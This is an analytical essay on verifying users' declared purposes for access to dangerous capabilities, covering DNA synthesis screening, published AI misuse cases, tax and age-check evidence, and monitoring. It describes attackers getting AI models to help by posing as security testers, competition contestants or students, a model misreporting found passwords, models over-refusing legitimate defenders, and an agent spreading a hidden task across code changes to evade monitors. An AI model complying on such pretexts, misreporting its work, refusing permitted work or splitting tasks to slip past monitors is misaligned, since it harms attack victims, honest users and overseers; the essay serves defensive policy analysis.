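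The policy makes customer verification binding for these suppliers, but verifying a customer doesn't establish a purpose. Suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve, which implies that they will first ask the customer questions. How closely they must examine the answers depends largely on standards that NIST hasn't written yet, and its work is subject to funding. In voluntary guidance published in 2023, the health department did mention purpose, saying that people without a "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose" shouldn't get certain genetic materials (Federal Register (2023)).

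The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A buyer's stated purpose at purchase is weak evidence of what colleagues will make with the machine three years later. New machines will therefore have to block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The rule doesn't apply to machines already in laboratories, according to 王.

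Private companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Two bills before Congress would extend screening to more of the market, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

The value of screening only part of the market depends on what happens to attackers after a refusal. Suppose four in five companies screen orders, each of these catches nine dangerous orders in ten, and an attacker picks companies at random. A single order has a 28% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five orders succeeds is about 81%. But if half of the refusals led to an arrest or scared the attacker into giving up, the chance of success would stay below 44%, however many companies the attacker planned to try.

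IFP relies on this kind of deterrence when it sets a target of 80% coverage. It compares screening to hidden radio trackers in cars, which reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had them. An attacker may be less afraid of a report to the FBI if the order uses a false name and a borrowed address, so deterrence depends on companies checking identity properly.

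Attackers also mustn't know which companies screen, so IFP opposes publishing a list of them. But the US government will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need the list to follow the rules, but an attacker could use it to see which companies to avoid. Some unlisted companies may still screen, so the attacker couldn't be sure which ones don't.

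Even good sequence screening may become less dependable. The day after the US policy came out, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new laboratory techniques had made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself. They are working on better screening and on ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. If software misses more of the dangerous orders, companies will have to learn more from the customer.

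The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is not legally binding. According to IFP, ministers have made mandatory screening a priority. IFP also cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on it. In January, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, noted that the European Commission had included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation. The proposal was not yet in force in June, so any EU-wide duty to verify purpose depends on the final text.

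France already has binding controls on DNA from listed pathogens, for pieces longer than 500 nucleotides. After the French rule became widely known in 2024, more companies adopted screening tools, and Edison and colleagues say the increase came specifically among those that served French researchers. Some of these companies had earlier turned down free tools. American rules can affect foreign companies in a similar way. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

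## Do attackers state false purposes to AI models, and do the models believe them?

Most people who use an AI model never apply for special access, so when they ask for something risky, the model itself acts as the gate. It decides within seconds whether to help, based on the request and any reason the user gives. It can't verify that reason by, for example, calling the user's employer, and a user it refuses can try again a minute later with a different one. Companies back the model up with classifiers and investigators, but these can't check the reason directly either.

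AI companies sometimes publish reports on the accounts they ban for misuse. The reports show that attackers do state false purposes, and that the models helped some of them.

### Hackers posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work, while the hackers chose targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

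The lie would have been hard to spot in any single request. Honest testers also scan networks and look for weak passwords, and the hackers mostly used the same open-source tools. Unlike honest testers, the hackers lacked the network owners' permission, but Claude had no way to ask the owners.

At its peak, the campaign sent several requests a second. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led it to detect the attack. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The cover story failed only after the hackers had done enough for their behaviour to give them away, and by then they had already broken into some of their targets.

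Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It sometimes said it had found working passwords when it hadn't, or presented public information as secret. An attacker with a more reliable model would spend less time checking its results.

### Competitions, coursework and research

Anthropic calls the cover story the key to getting Claude's help, but its report describes no attempt without one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) provides a clearer comparison. A China-linked hacker asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in an already compromised system, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer for safety reasons. The hacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, where contestants practise breaking into systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system. The hacker reworded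 the request at the same time, so the claim may not explain the whole change in Gemini's response.

The refusal barely slowed the hacker, who found a story that worked on the next attempt. According to Google, the hacker kept using the same excuse for several weeks, including to get help with phishing. Google eventually disabled the hacker's accounts and trained its models to resist this kind of request. But it pointed out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Competition puzzles imitate real flaws, so honest contestants need much the same answers as attackers.

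After Gemini refused some of its requests, an Iranian state-sponsored group claimed to be a student finishing a university project, or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't report how often these stories worked. The Iranian group later asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of a server it used to control infected computers. These details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign, but a more careful group would have left them out.

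Some attackers really are students. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in the computing and communications school of a university in Hunan. If they had told Claude they were students, their university could have confirmed it, but that would not have revealed their plans.

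In late 2025 the Chinese hacking group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool and asked Gemini to analyse test results for specific American targets, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google wrote that this blurred the line between a routine security assessment and preparation for an attack. Google could at least investigate the named targets, because a researcher who tests a company's systems should have its permission. Gemini could have asked for proof of permission, but it would have had to judge that from whatever the hackers pasted into the chat.

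### Attackers who don't bother to lie

Other malicious users are open about what they are doing. In October 2025 somebody linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user gave no false purpose for either request. A few workers at a romance scam in Cambodia even told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer", for example when asking for tax advice.

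People can also lie to the public without lying to the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. One group posed online as Americans worried about the cost of electricity. In the other, a user told ChatGPT that the social media accounts were a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and asked for content that would benefit China. Both groups hid their location because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but they were fairly open with ChatGPT about what they were doing.

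A request may also come without a stated purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a malicious program that automatically sent Gemini a fixed request for code. Google thought the request was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. Requiring a reason wouldn't help much, since the program's author could add one to the fixed text.

Attackers have more reason to lie when the truth would get them refused. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests in one Iranian operation, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. The figure comes from one user's requests, so it isn't Claude's general refusal rate.

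Sometimes a user's other work contradicts the declared purpose. One user Anthropic banned had claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but used Claude to draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, both in Chinese. Anthropic concluded that the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer and was writing for the Chinese navy. In a price enquiry, a Russian buyer claimed that a customer wanted German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, for civilian biomedical work. The buyer also used Claude to help write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Anyone who read the enquiry alongside the briefings would doubt the biomedical claim, though the enquiry looks mundane by itself.

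### Why the reports don't give a rate

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. The count doesn't show how many of those users gave a false reason, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic missed. The case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report don't show how common false reasons are either, because Anthropic says they cover the most notable and novel activity it has found rather than typical misuse.

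Companies' records of the attackers they catch probably under-represent the lies that work, because a refusal can draw attention to an account. Suppose 100 attackers state false purposes and the model refuses half of them. If the company later catches 60% of the attackers the model refused and 20% of those it helped, its records will include 30 who were refused and 10 who were helped. The model will have refused three-quarters of the liars in the records, but only half of all the liars.

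Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used in the 2025 espionage campaign, but thought that attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways. Google's cases make that plausible, but examples selected by two companies can't show how common the behaviour is.

A company could learn more by randomly sampling conversations in which users make a particular claim, such as being a competition contestant, and comparing each claim with the rest of the account's activity. It would still miss careful liars, but it could estimate how many honest people make the claim, which case studies of banned accounts don't show.

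### The same request with different reasons

In an experiment, researchers write the stated purposes themselves, so they know exactly what changed between requests. Linder and colleagues showed that a request's opening lines can decide whether a model complies, but they tested only one pair of requests, which is too few to estimate how often that happens.

Honest users don't always benefit from explaining themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US competition in which student teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They also refused more often when users said they were authorised to do the work. The students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when they wanted something risky, which could explain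 part of the difference. But the paper suggests the models treated the justification itself as a sign of manipulation.

Everyone in this sample was defending a network, so each refusal turned away someone with a legitimate purpose. Treating claims of authorisation as suspicious would make sense if attackers made them more often than honest users did. But if explaining their purpose makes a refusal more likely, honest users also learn to say less, which leaves investigators with less to compare with later behaviour.

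*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) placed sensitive questions in contexts that made an answer either safe or unsafe. The context significantly changed people's judgements of whether a model should answer. The models' judgements often differed from people's, particularly when commercial models judged safe contexts, which suggests that these models were too cautious there. But the test presents the context as fact, while a model in ordinary use has only the user's word for it. A model trained to do well on this test might therefore become easier to deceive. To help a nurse more than a poisoner who claims to be one, it would need other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or information from the company whose product the person is using.

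### Picturing everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave. It says that Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves, but that unverified reasons can still make a harmless or harmful reading of a request more likely. It suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that would be best for the whole group.

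The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, says that a model should refuse to give someone shoplifting tips but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pretend to own a shop. It argues that in that case responsibility shifts to the person misusing the model. Anthropic's constitution also says that people who give false context take on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

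There is a good case for this approach. Most people who say they own a shop and worry about theft are probably telling the truth, and a model that treated them all as thieves would insult honest people and withhold useful advice from them. We don't usually blame a locksmith who took reasonable care but was deceived by a burglar. The constitution also says that Claude isn't the only safeguard, so it doesn't need to act as if every mistake would go uncorrected.

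Moving the blame may matter to a court, or to somebody judging whether the model behaved reasonably, but it doesn't reduce the harm to an organisation whose data the hackers stole.

How much benefit of the doubt a model can afford depends on what a liar could do with the answer. Suppose each honest user gains $50 from an answer. The model does more good than harm on average if the share of users who would misuse it is below:

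benefit to an honest user ÷ (benefit to an honest user + harm from a malicious one)

| Illustrative harm from one misuse | Largest acceptable share of malicious users |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| $10 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| $1 trillion | About 1 in 20 billion |

These figures assume that a malicious user couldn't have done the harm without the answer. If the same information is in any library, refusing prevents much less harm and the acceptable share is higher.

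A model's policy can also change who sends a given message. Suppose 1,000 real contestants and one attacker tell a model that they are in a hacking competition. If the model helps them all, and nine more attackers hear that the excuse works, the share of attackers rises from about 0.1% to 1%. The hacker who kept returning to Gemini with the same story shows how quickly attackers can start to learn which excuses work. The policy therefore needs to account for the people who would send the message once the policy was widely known.

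Sometimes the model can use the stated purpose to limit its answer. A student writing a paper about malware needs to know how it spreads and whom it has harmed, but probably doesn't need a working copy. If the model gives only what the paper requires, a liar gets little of use. This works less well for contestants in hacking competitions because they, like attackers, may need a working exploit.

### When one success could be catastrophic

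Under its constitution, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, would use them to harm others. In the bottom row of the table, where one misuse could cause $1 trillion of damage, even one malicious user among everyone on Earth would be too many. No stated reason could make a model confident enough that a user isn't malicious, so it should refuse whatever reason the user gives.

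It is hard to decide which biology questions belong in this category. Anthropic published five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, though it doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. One researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early or help somebody create one. The researcher worked in a credible institution but hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models whatever reason the user gives, so the researcher used two of its weakest models.

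The classifiers let through much of the work in two other cases, which involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

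One company's refusals also have a limited effect if another company's model will answer. In the first of the five cases, a platform serving dozens of life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

Refusing everyone connected to a suspicious institution would stop a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some scientists also may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such researchers could state a false purpose to a model in good faith.

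## Do people misstate less when their answers can be checked?

Nobody seems to have compared a large random sample of declared purposes with the truth, but researchers have done this for declared income and age. Auditors can go through a taxpayer's accounts, and researchers can use surveys to compare children's real ages with the ones on their profiles. In both cases, researchers can also compare answers that can be checked with answers that can't.

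### Income

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, a random selection from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

People hid only 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority. They hid 37% of the income that only they reported, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat*. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so people hid roughly 2% overall, and almost nine-tenths of the hidden income was income that no one else reported.

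Some of the gap between 0.3% and 37% may come from differences between people. Danes choose whether to be salaried clerks or self-employed plumbers, and people who like to hide money may prefer work that lets them. The audits and letters avoid this problem because they were assigned at random. Kleven and colleagues found that people reported more of their income after an audit or a threatening letter, especially if the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. This fits Becker's theory that a greater chance of being caught deters people.

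The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, finds a similar pattern. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups income by "visibility", meaning how much the IRS learns about it from someone other than the taxpayer.

| What other people do | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Report the income and withhold tax from it, as employers do with wages | 1% |
| Report the income but withhold no tax | 6% |
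| Report little or nothing, as with most sole traders' earnings | 55% |

These rates come from tax returns for 2014–2016, and the IRS's projections for 2022 assume that behaviour hadn't changed. Johnson, who used to run the agency's data work, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update planned for autumn 2025 is late.

The 55% is a share of income, not of people. If ten sole traders earn the same amount, the rate is 50% whether five of them report nothing or all ten hide half. The 55% also includes honest mistakes, which are easier to make when nobody sends the taxpayer a form with the right number on it. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that deliberate fraud costs the US government $116–304 billion a year, while the IRS projected that people and companies understated their tax by $539 billion on returns they filed on time. GAO's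 estimate also includes tax evaded in the hidden economy, so the two don't cover quite the same things, but even at the top of GAO's range, over $200 billion of the understated tax probably wasn't fraud.

Auditors miss some hidden income too, so the IRS statistically estimates how much they missed and adds it to the total. An AI company could use covert tests to make a similar correction to its count of false purposes.

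The difference between the first two rows of the table may show a second way to discourage lying, which is to reduce what people can gain from it. An employee whose employer has already paid the tax would have to lie to get it back. Anthropic's scanning tool, which lists flaws but won't write exploits, similarly gives a liar less than direct access to the model would.

### Age

Until 2025, many online services in Britain asked new users for a date of birth and accepted whatever they typed. In BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'*, journalists set up accounts on several major platforms with new email addresses and an adult's age, and none of the platforms asked for proof.

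In 2022, a study for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over. By August 2024 the figure was 22%, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Ofcom had seen signs that services were checking dates of birth more often, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean children had become more honest. The denominator of the 22% includes children who were happy with a child's account, so the share who gave a false age must have been higher among those who wanted an adult's account.

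Biometric Update describes the 22% as children who lie that they are 18 or over, but some of them probably never said so. If an eight-year-old claims to be 13 to open an account, the account will list the child as 18 five years later, when the child is really 13, and may then unlock adult features the child never asked for. The same could happen in a trusted-access programme. Someone who exaggerated a little to get a weak model might later get a much stronger one on the same declaration, unless the company asks again when it adds the new model.

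### What changed when Britain required real checks

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or certain other harmful material to use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom decided that asking users to declare their age can't meet this standard. The regulator accepts methods such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face, matching the user to a photo ID, and asking a bank or mobile phone company.

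Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers mainly the first six months.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks completed on 32 services in six months | 3 million | 69 million |
| Children who met a check stronger than self-declaration, among those asked to prove their age | 25% | 43% |
| Children aged 11 to 17 who recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |

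The second row covers only children who had been required to prove their age, so it makes real checks look more common than they were. About half of children had been required to do so, up from 41%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Multiplying these shares by the percentages in the second row suggests that only about a fifth of children on popular services had faced a real check by January 2026, compared with a tenth before.

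On average across the services, 58% of users who completed a check were classed as adults. The other 42% included some adults, because Ofcom recommends that services using face estimation set the pass mark above 18 to allow for imprecise estimates. Some young adults therefore fail and have to prove their age another way.

Age checks seem to have kept many children off the pornography sites that used them. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all the visits lasted under 30 seconds. But nearly half of the sites the children visited had no checks. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks, and 10 of the 17 sites without checks in Ofcom's traffic analysis gained visitors. A site with effective checks may just send people to a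 competitor, as a DNA seller may when it refuses an order.

Some of the visitors who left were probably adults who could have passed but didn't want to hand over personal data. Users can also get round the checks with a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. Only 5% of children told Ofcom that they had used one to get past an age limit, though children may not want to admit this to a regulator.

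Four of the nine social media services Ofcom examined still start by asking users their age, then use software to infer from their activity whether they are children. This is a closer parallel to checking a user's declared purpose against what they later do. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and thinks they may have missed large numbers of children. The software also can't infer anything until a child has used the service for a while, and the child may see harmful material in that time.

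Purpose should be even harder to infer than age. A 12-year-old probably behaves like a 12-year-old on most days, which gives the software plenty of evidence, but an attacker posing as a penetration tester can do ordinary security work for months and misuse the model on one afternoon.

The last row of the table shows no improvement in what children see, but this isn't a clean test of age checks because what children see also depends on whether services recognise harmful posts and stop recommending them. There is also no direct measure of whether fewer children now give a false age. According to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, Ofcom cancelled the next round of its survey because the method was no longer feasible under the new rules.

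### Promising to be honest

A gatekeeper could also try to make people more honest without checking their answers. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, claimed that people lie less on a form if they sign a statement of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The theory was that signing first gets people thinking about honesty before they answer. The finding was attractive because moving a signature takes almost no effort, and several government agencies adopted the practice.

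Signing first made no difference in later experiments. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five new experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 people in total, and a repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments. All five people who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote this one. The journal retracted the original in September 2021 (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*), after outside researchers found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in its field experiment with an insurance company.

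Kristal and colleagues tested where the signature should go, not whether a promise helps at all. In some laboratory and online experiments, people cheated less after making an honesty pledge. So a pledge on an AI company's application form might discourage a student from claiming to be a professional. But these experiments, like the laboratory tests of cheap talk, didn't recruit people who were planning a crime. A gatekeeper that added a pledge and then relaxed a real check would probably be worse off.

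### From income and age to purpose

We can't infer from the tax rates how many applicants lie about their purpose, because the incentives are different. Almost any taxpayer saves money by hiding income, and a child who wants an adult's account has to lie to get it. A security researcher with a legitimate purpose gains nothing by lying, since the truth should be enough to get access. False purposes are therefore probably much rarer than the 37% and 55% rates for unchecked income. But someone planning an attack has to lie, so most of the dangerous applicants will be among those who lie.

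A check can also greatly reduce the number of lies without stopping any attackers. Suppose 1,000 applicants to a programme make false declarations. Of these, 990 exaggerate their credentials but mean no harm, and 10 are attackers with a false story. The company announces a check that deters 95% of the exaggerators but none of the attackers, who have prepared for it. False declarations fall by 94%, to about 60, but the company still faces all 10 attackers. The tax and age studies mostly measure people like the exaggerators. They show that ordinary people lie less when they expect a check, but they reveal little about how a determined attacker would respond.

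Checks on wages work so well partly because the employer supplies the record. The employer reports the wage before the employee files a tax return, and has its own reason not to understate it, because wages are a cost that reduces the employer's tax. Nobody keeps such a record of an applicant's purpose, but independent witnesses can confirm some related facts. For example, a client can confirm that it agreed to a penetration test, and has every reason to deny agreeing to one it never ordered. A university's word about its own researcher is weaker evidence because the university has mixed incentives.

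The Danish audits also affected people who had to file again the next year. Someone who has just been audited has good reason to expect another audit and to report more income. An attacker may need access only once, and can abandon the account as soon as the model has produced a working exploit. A check a year later might keep honest users careful, but it would come too late to change what such an attacker declared.

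## Which added checks catch a false declaration, and what do they cost honest applicants?

A declaration can be a lie from the start, become false when an honest user's plans change, or stay true of the applicant while somebody else uses their access. Most checks that gatekeepers add to a declaration catch only one or two of these failures. The checks also differ in how many honest people they delay or shut out.

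### Checks before access

An identity check matches a person to a document. Anthropic asks individuals to show the physical document, not a photocopy. The check catches people who apply under a false name but misses anyone who gives a real name and a false purpose, as the security workers in the BlackCat case could have done. It also makes later bans, audits and prosecutions more effective.

A reviewer can also look the applicant up in a registry that someone else keeps, such as a list of accredited testing firms. This catches false claims about the applicant's standing, provided the registrar checked something relevant. GAO's investigators, for example, had properly incorporated their invented companies, so a company register would have listed them. The Danish tax results suggest that outside records can make people's answers much more accurate, but no registry covers what an applicant plans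 to do.

An institution that vouches for an applicant can confirm that a project exists and that the applicant works on it. If it keeps monitoring the project, it may also notice changes. Careful insiders and front institutions can still get past this check. There is little evidence of how well the check works, because the main proposal for biology is untested and nobody seems to have published a trial in which fictitious researchers sought an institution's backing.

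In cybersecurity, requiring proof of authority over the target is the closest thing to checking an applicant's purpose before granting access. Under OpenAI's terms for Daybreak, for example, dual-use work is abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it, so the same network scan can be permitted or forbidden depending on what the network's owner agreed to.

A gatekeeper can check the declaration with the target website's owner, using contact details it found itself. It can also ask the applicant to place a code on the website, as the organisations that issue websites' security certificates do. The owner's answer is better evidence, because a code proves only that the applicant controls the website, and an intruder who has already broken in may control it too.

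Most of the evidence for this check comes from other fields. In GAO's 2016 test, for example, the two regulators that required proof turned away the fictitious companies. The check has no close equivalent in biology, where a researcher doesn't need an owner's permission to ask about a virus.

### Limits on scope and seats

A narrow scope doesn't expose a lie by itself. It reduces what a liar can do and makes later contradictions easier to see.

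Seat limits make it harder to pass access around. Anthropic counts every administrator in an organisation towards the limits on its two higher tiers. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds the limit loses the programme in all its workspaces. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into a product for outsiders. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires single sign-on for the Red tier, which should let an employer cut off someone who leaves.

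These limits work against borrowed accounts and resale, but an impostor who attacks from their own seat stays within them. Neither company has published figures on how much the limits reduce account sharing.

### Comparing use with the declared purpose

Monitoring can catch all three failures because it covers what the account does. The declaration covers the organisation, the kind of work and perhaps the systems involved. The gatekeeper can compare it with the user's requests, the model's answers, the tools the model ran, and when and where the user signed in.

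A mismatch may appear when the target belongs to a company the user never mentioned, or when a user who declared malware analysis starts writing phishing emails. An account that one engineer used during office hours may suddenly run all night from another country, which could mean someone has stolen the password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse involves stolen business accounts, and that these are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

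A single request seldom reveals enough to compare with the declared purpose. OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and that attackers may disguise threats as routine research. In a simulation reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), comparing activity across many accounts caught misuse about 30% earlier than judging each session alone, though the advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

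Giving a monitor a longer history may not be enough either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply saw more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

#### False alarms

The same benchmark paper notes that a company can in practice stop or investigate only a small share of harmless traffic. It therefore scores monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms.

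In the earlier example, 9,481 honest applicants and 2 malicious ones got through the gate. If a monitor flags 80% of the malicious users and 1% of the honest ones each month, it will flag about 95 honest users and 1.6 malicious ones in the first month, so about one flag in 60 will be correct. At half an hour per flag, reviewing them would take about 48 hours of work, which a small team can manage. Automatic bans would be a bad idea because nearly all of them would fall on honest people. If false alarms occur at random, about 11% of honest users would face at least one in a year.

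A milder response to flagged users makes false alarms less harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An honest researcher flagged by mistake would lose some answers but keep the account.

#### Why data retention matters

A monitor can compare a request with earlier ones only if the company still has them. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, the company by default keeps users' exchanges with its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. If a user spread a project over eight weeks, about half of the record could be gone by the end, unless some of the activity had already been flagged.

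Keeping data longer would help investigators, but many businesses can't accept even 30 days. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that few outsiders may see. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded in 2026 with systems that look for patterns over time without showing the content to the AI company's staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies in August, and Anthropic announced its alternative soon afterwards.

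| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content can stay | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
| What looks for misuse | Automated systems that read a rolling window of traffic | Automated systems that read related interactions together |
| Who sees the flagged content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
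| What the AI company's staff see | No human review by Anthropic required | The type and severity of the alert |

Both designs work well when an honest customer has a dishonest employee or a stolen password. A bank's security team, for example, knows its staff and can ask what someone was doing. The designs work much less well when the customer is an impostor organisation, because the people who receive the details of the alert may be the people who caused it. Anthropic's enforcement systems and real-time filters still apply to customers with zero retention, and OpenAI can act on the signal it receives.

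But the signal may be weak evidence of purpose. If a penetration-testing firm triggers a severe alert for exploit development, OpenAI's staff will learn that the firm is doing the kind of work it declared. They would need to know whose system the firm was testing to find out whether the client had agreed. A genuine customer may share that information, but an impostor has no reason to. Neither company's announcement states whether its automated system compares the traffic with the customer's declared purpose.

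#### When honest and harmful work look the same

Even complete records can't always show whether someone's work matches their declared purpose. A defender may write the same exploit as an attacker to confirm that a flaw is real, and someone who studies malware has to handle it. A mismatch appears only when the work includes something the declaration rules out, such as the wrong target or a step that a defender wouldn't take.

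Monitoring has caught real attackers who stated false purposes, though in the 2025 espionage campaign it did so only after the first break-ins. Nobody has published the share of false purposes that monitoring catches, so the evidence doesn't show how reliable it is.

### Later audits, bans and penalties

In an audit, the gatekeeper asks some approved users for evidence of what they did, such as a client's contract or the final test report. This can expose a project that was invented or that drifted from its declared purpose. Audits made Danish taxpayers report more accurately. But determined liars can prepare for an audit, as prosecutors allege the Super Micro defendants did, or finish what they planned to do before it happens.

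Revoking access limits further harm only after someone has detected the misuse, and only if the user can't quickly return. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May did return quickly. Shared exclusion lists would make it harder for banned users to switch companies, but would also do more harm to honest applicants who are listed by mistake.

Legal penalties mainly deter people whom the courts can identify and reach. The evidence for that comes mostly from ordinary crime and tax.

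| Check | Lie from the start | Plans change later | Someone else uses the access | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Only a false name | No | Only if repeated at sign-in | Weak for purpose |
| Independent registry | False claims of standing | No | No | Good for facts that others record |
| Institution vouches | Often, if it knows the project | If it keeps watching | Sometimes | Mostly untested |
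| Proof of authority over the target | Yes, if the owner confirms | If repeated for each target | No | A few tests in other fields |
| Narrow scope and seat limits | No, but they limit the harm | They make it easier to see | They make sharing harder | No published results |
| Monitoring of use | If the work contradicts the declaration | Yes, on the same condition | If behaviour changes | Real cases and simulations, but no catch rate |
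| Later audit | If records exist | If records exist | Sometimes | Strong for ordinary people, weak for attackers |
| Revocation and exclusion lists | Only after detection | Only after detection | Only after detection | Weak alone |
| Legal penalties | By deterrence | By deterrence | By deterrence | Moderate for people within reach |

### An impostor with a real passport

Suppose a man with a genuine passport wants to break into a hospital's network. He applies for access to a permissive cyber model and says the hospital has hired him to test its defences.

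A freelancer who falsely claims that a hospital has hired him can still pass an identity check under his real name and hold a genuine security certificate, which the certification body will confirm. If the gatekeeper requires an employer to vouch for him, it will refuse him along with every honest freelancer. If it instead phones the hospital through its main switchboard, it will learn that nobody there has hired him.

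The phone call worked because the man had named a project that a specific outsider could deny. Suppose he applies again a week later and says that he looks for flaws in free software on his own computer, which leaves the gatekeeper with nobody to call. Many honest researchers would give the same description, so refusing it would shut them out too. A gatekeeper that kept a record of the first application could at least ask him why he no longer mentions the hospital job.

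If he gets in, the monitor can check his requests against the narrow scope he declared. He said he wouldn't touch other people's systems, so a request that contains the hospital's network address contradicts his declaration. The monitor flags it, and a reviewer reads the flag two days later. Unless the system pauses his access in the meantime, he can use the model for those two days. If his requests never reveal the target, the reviewer will see only somebody studying free software, as he declared.

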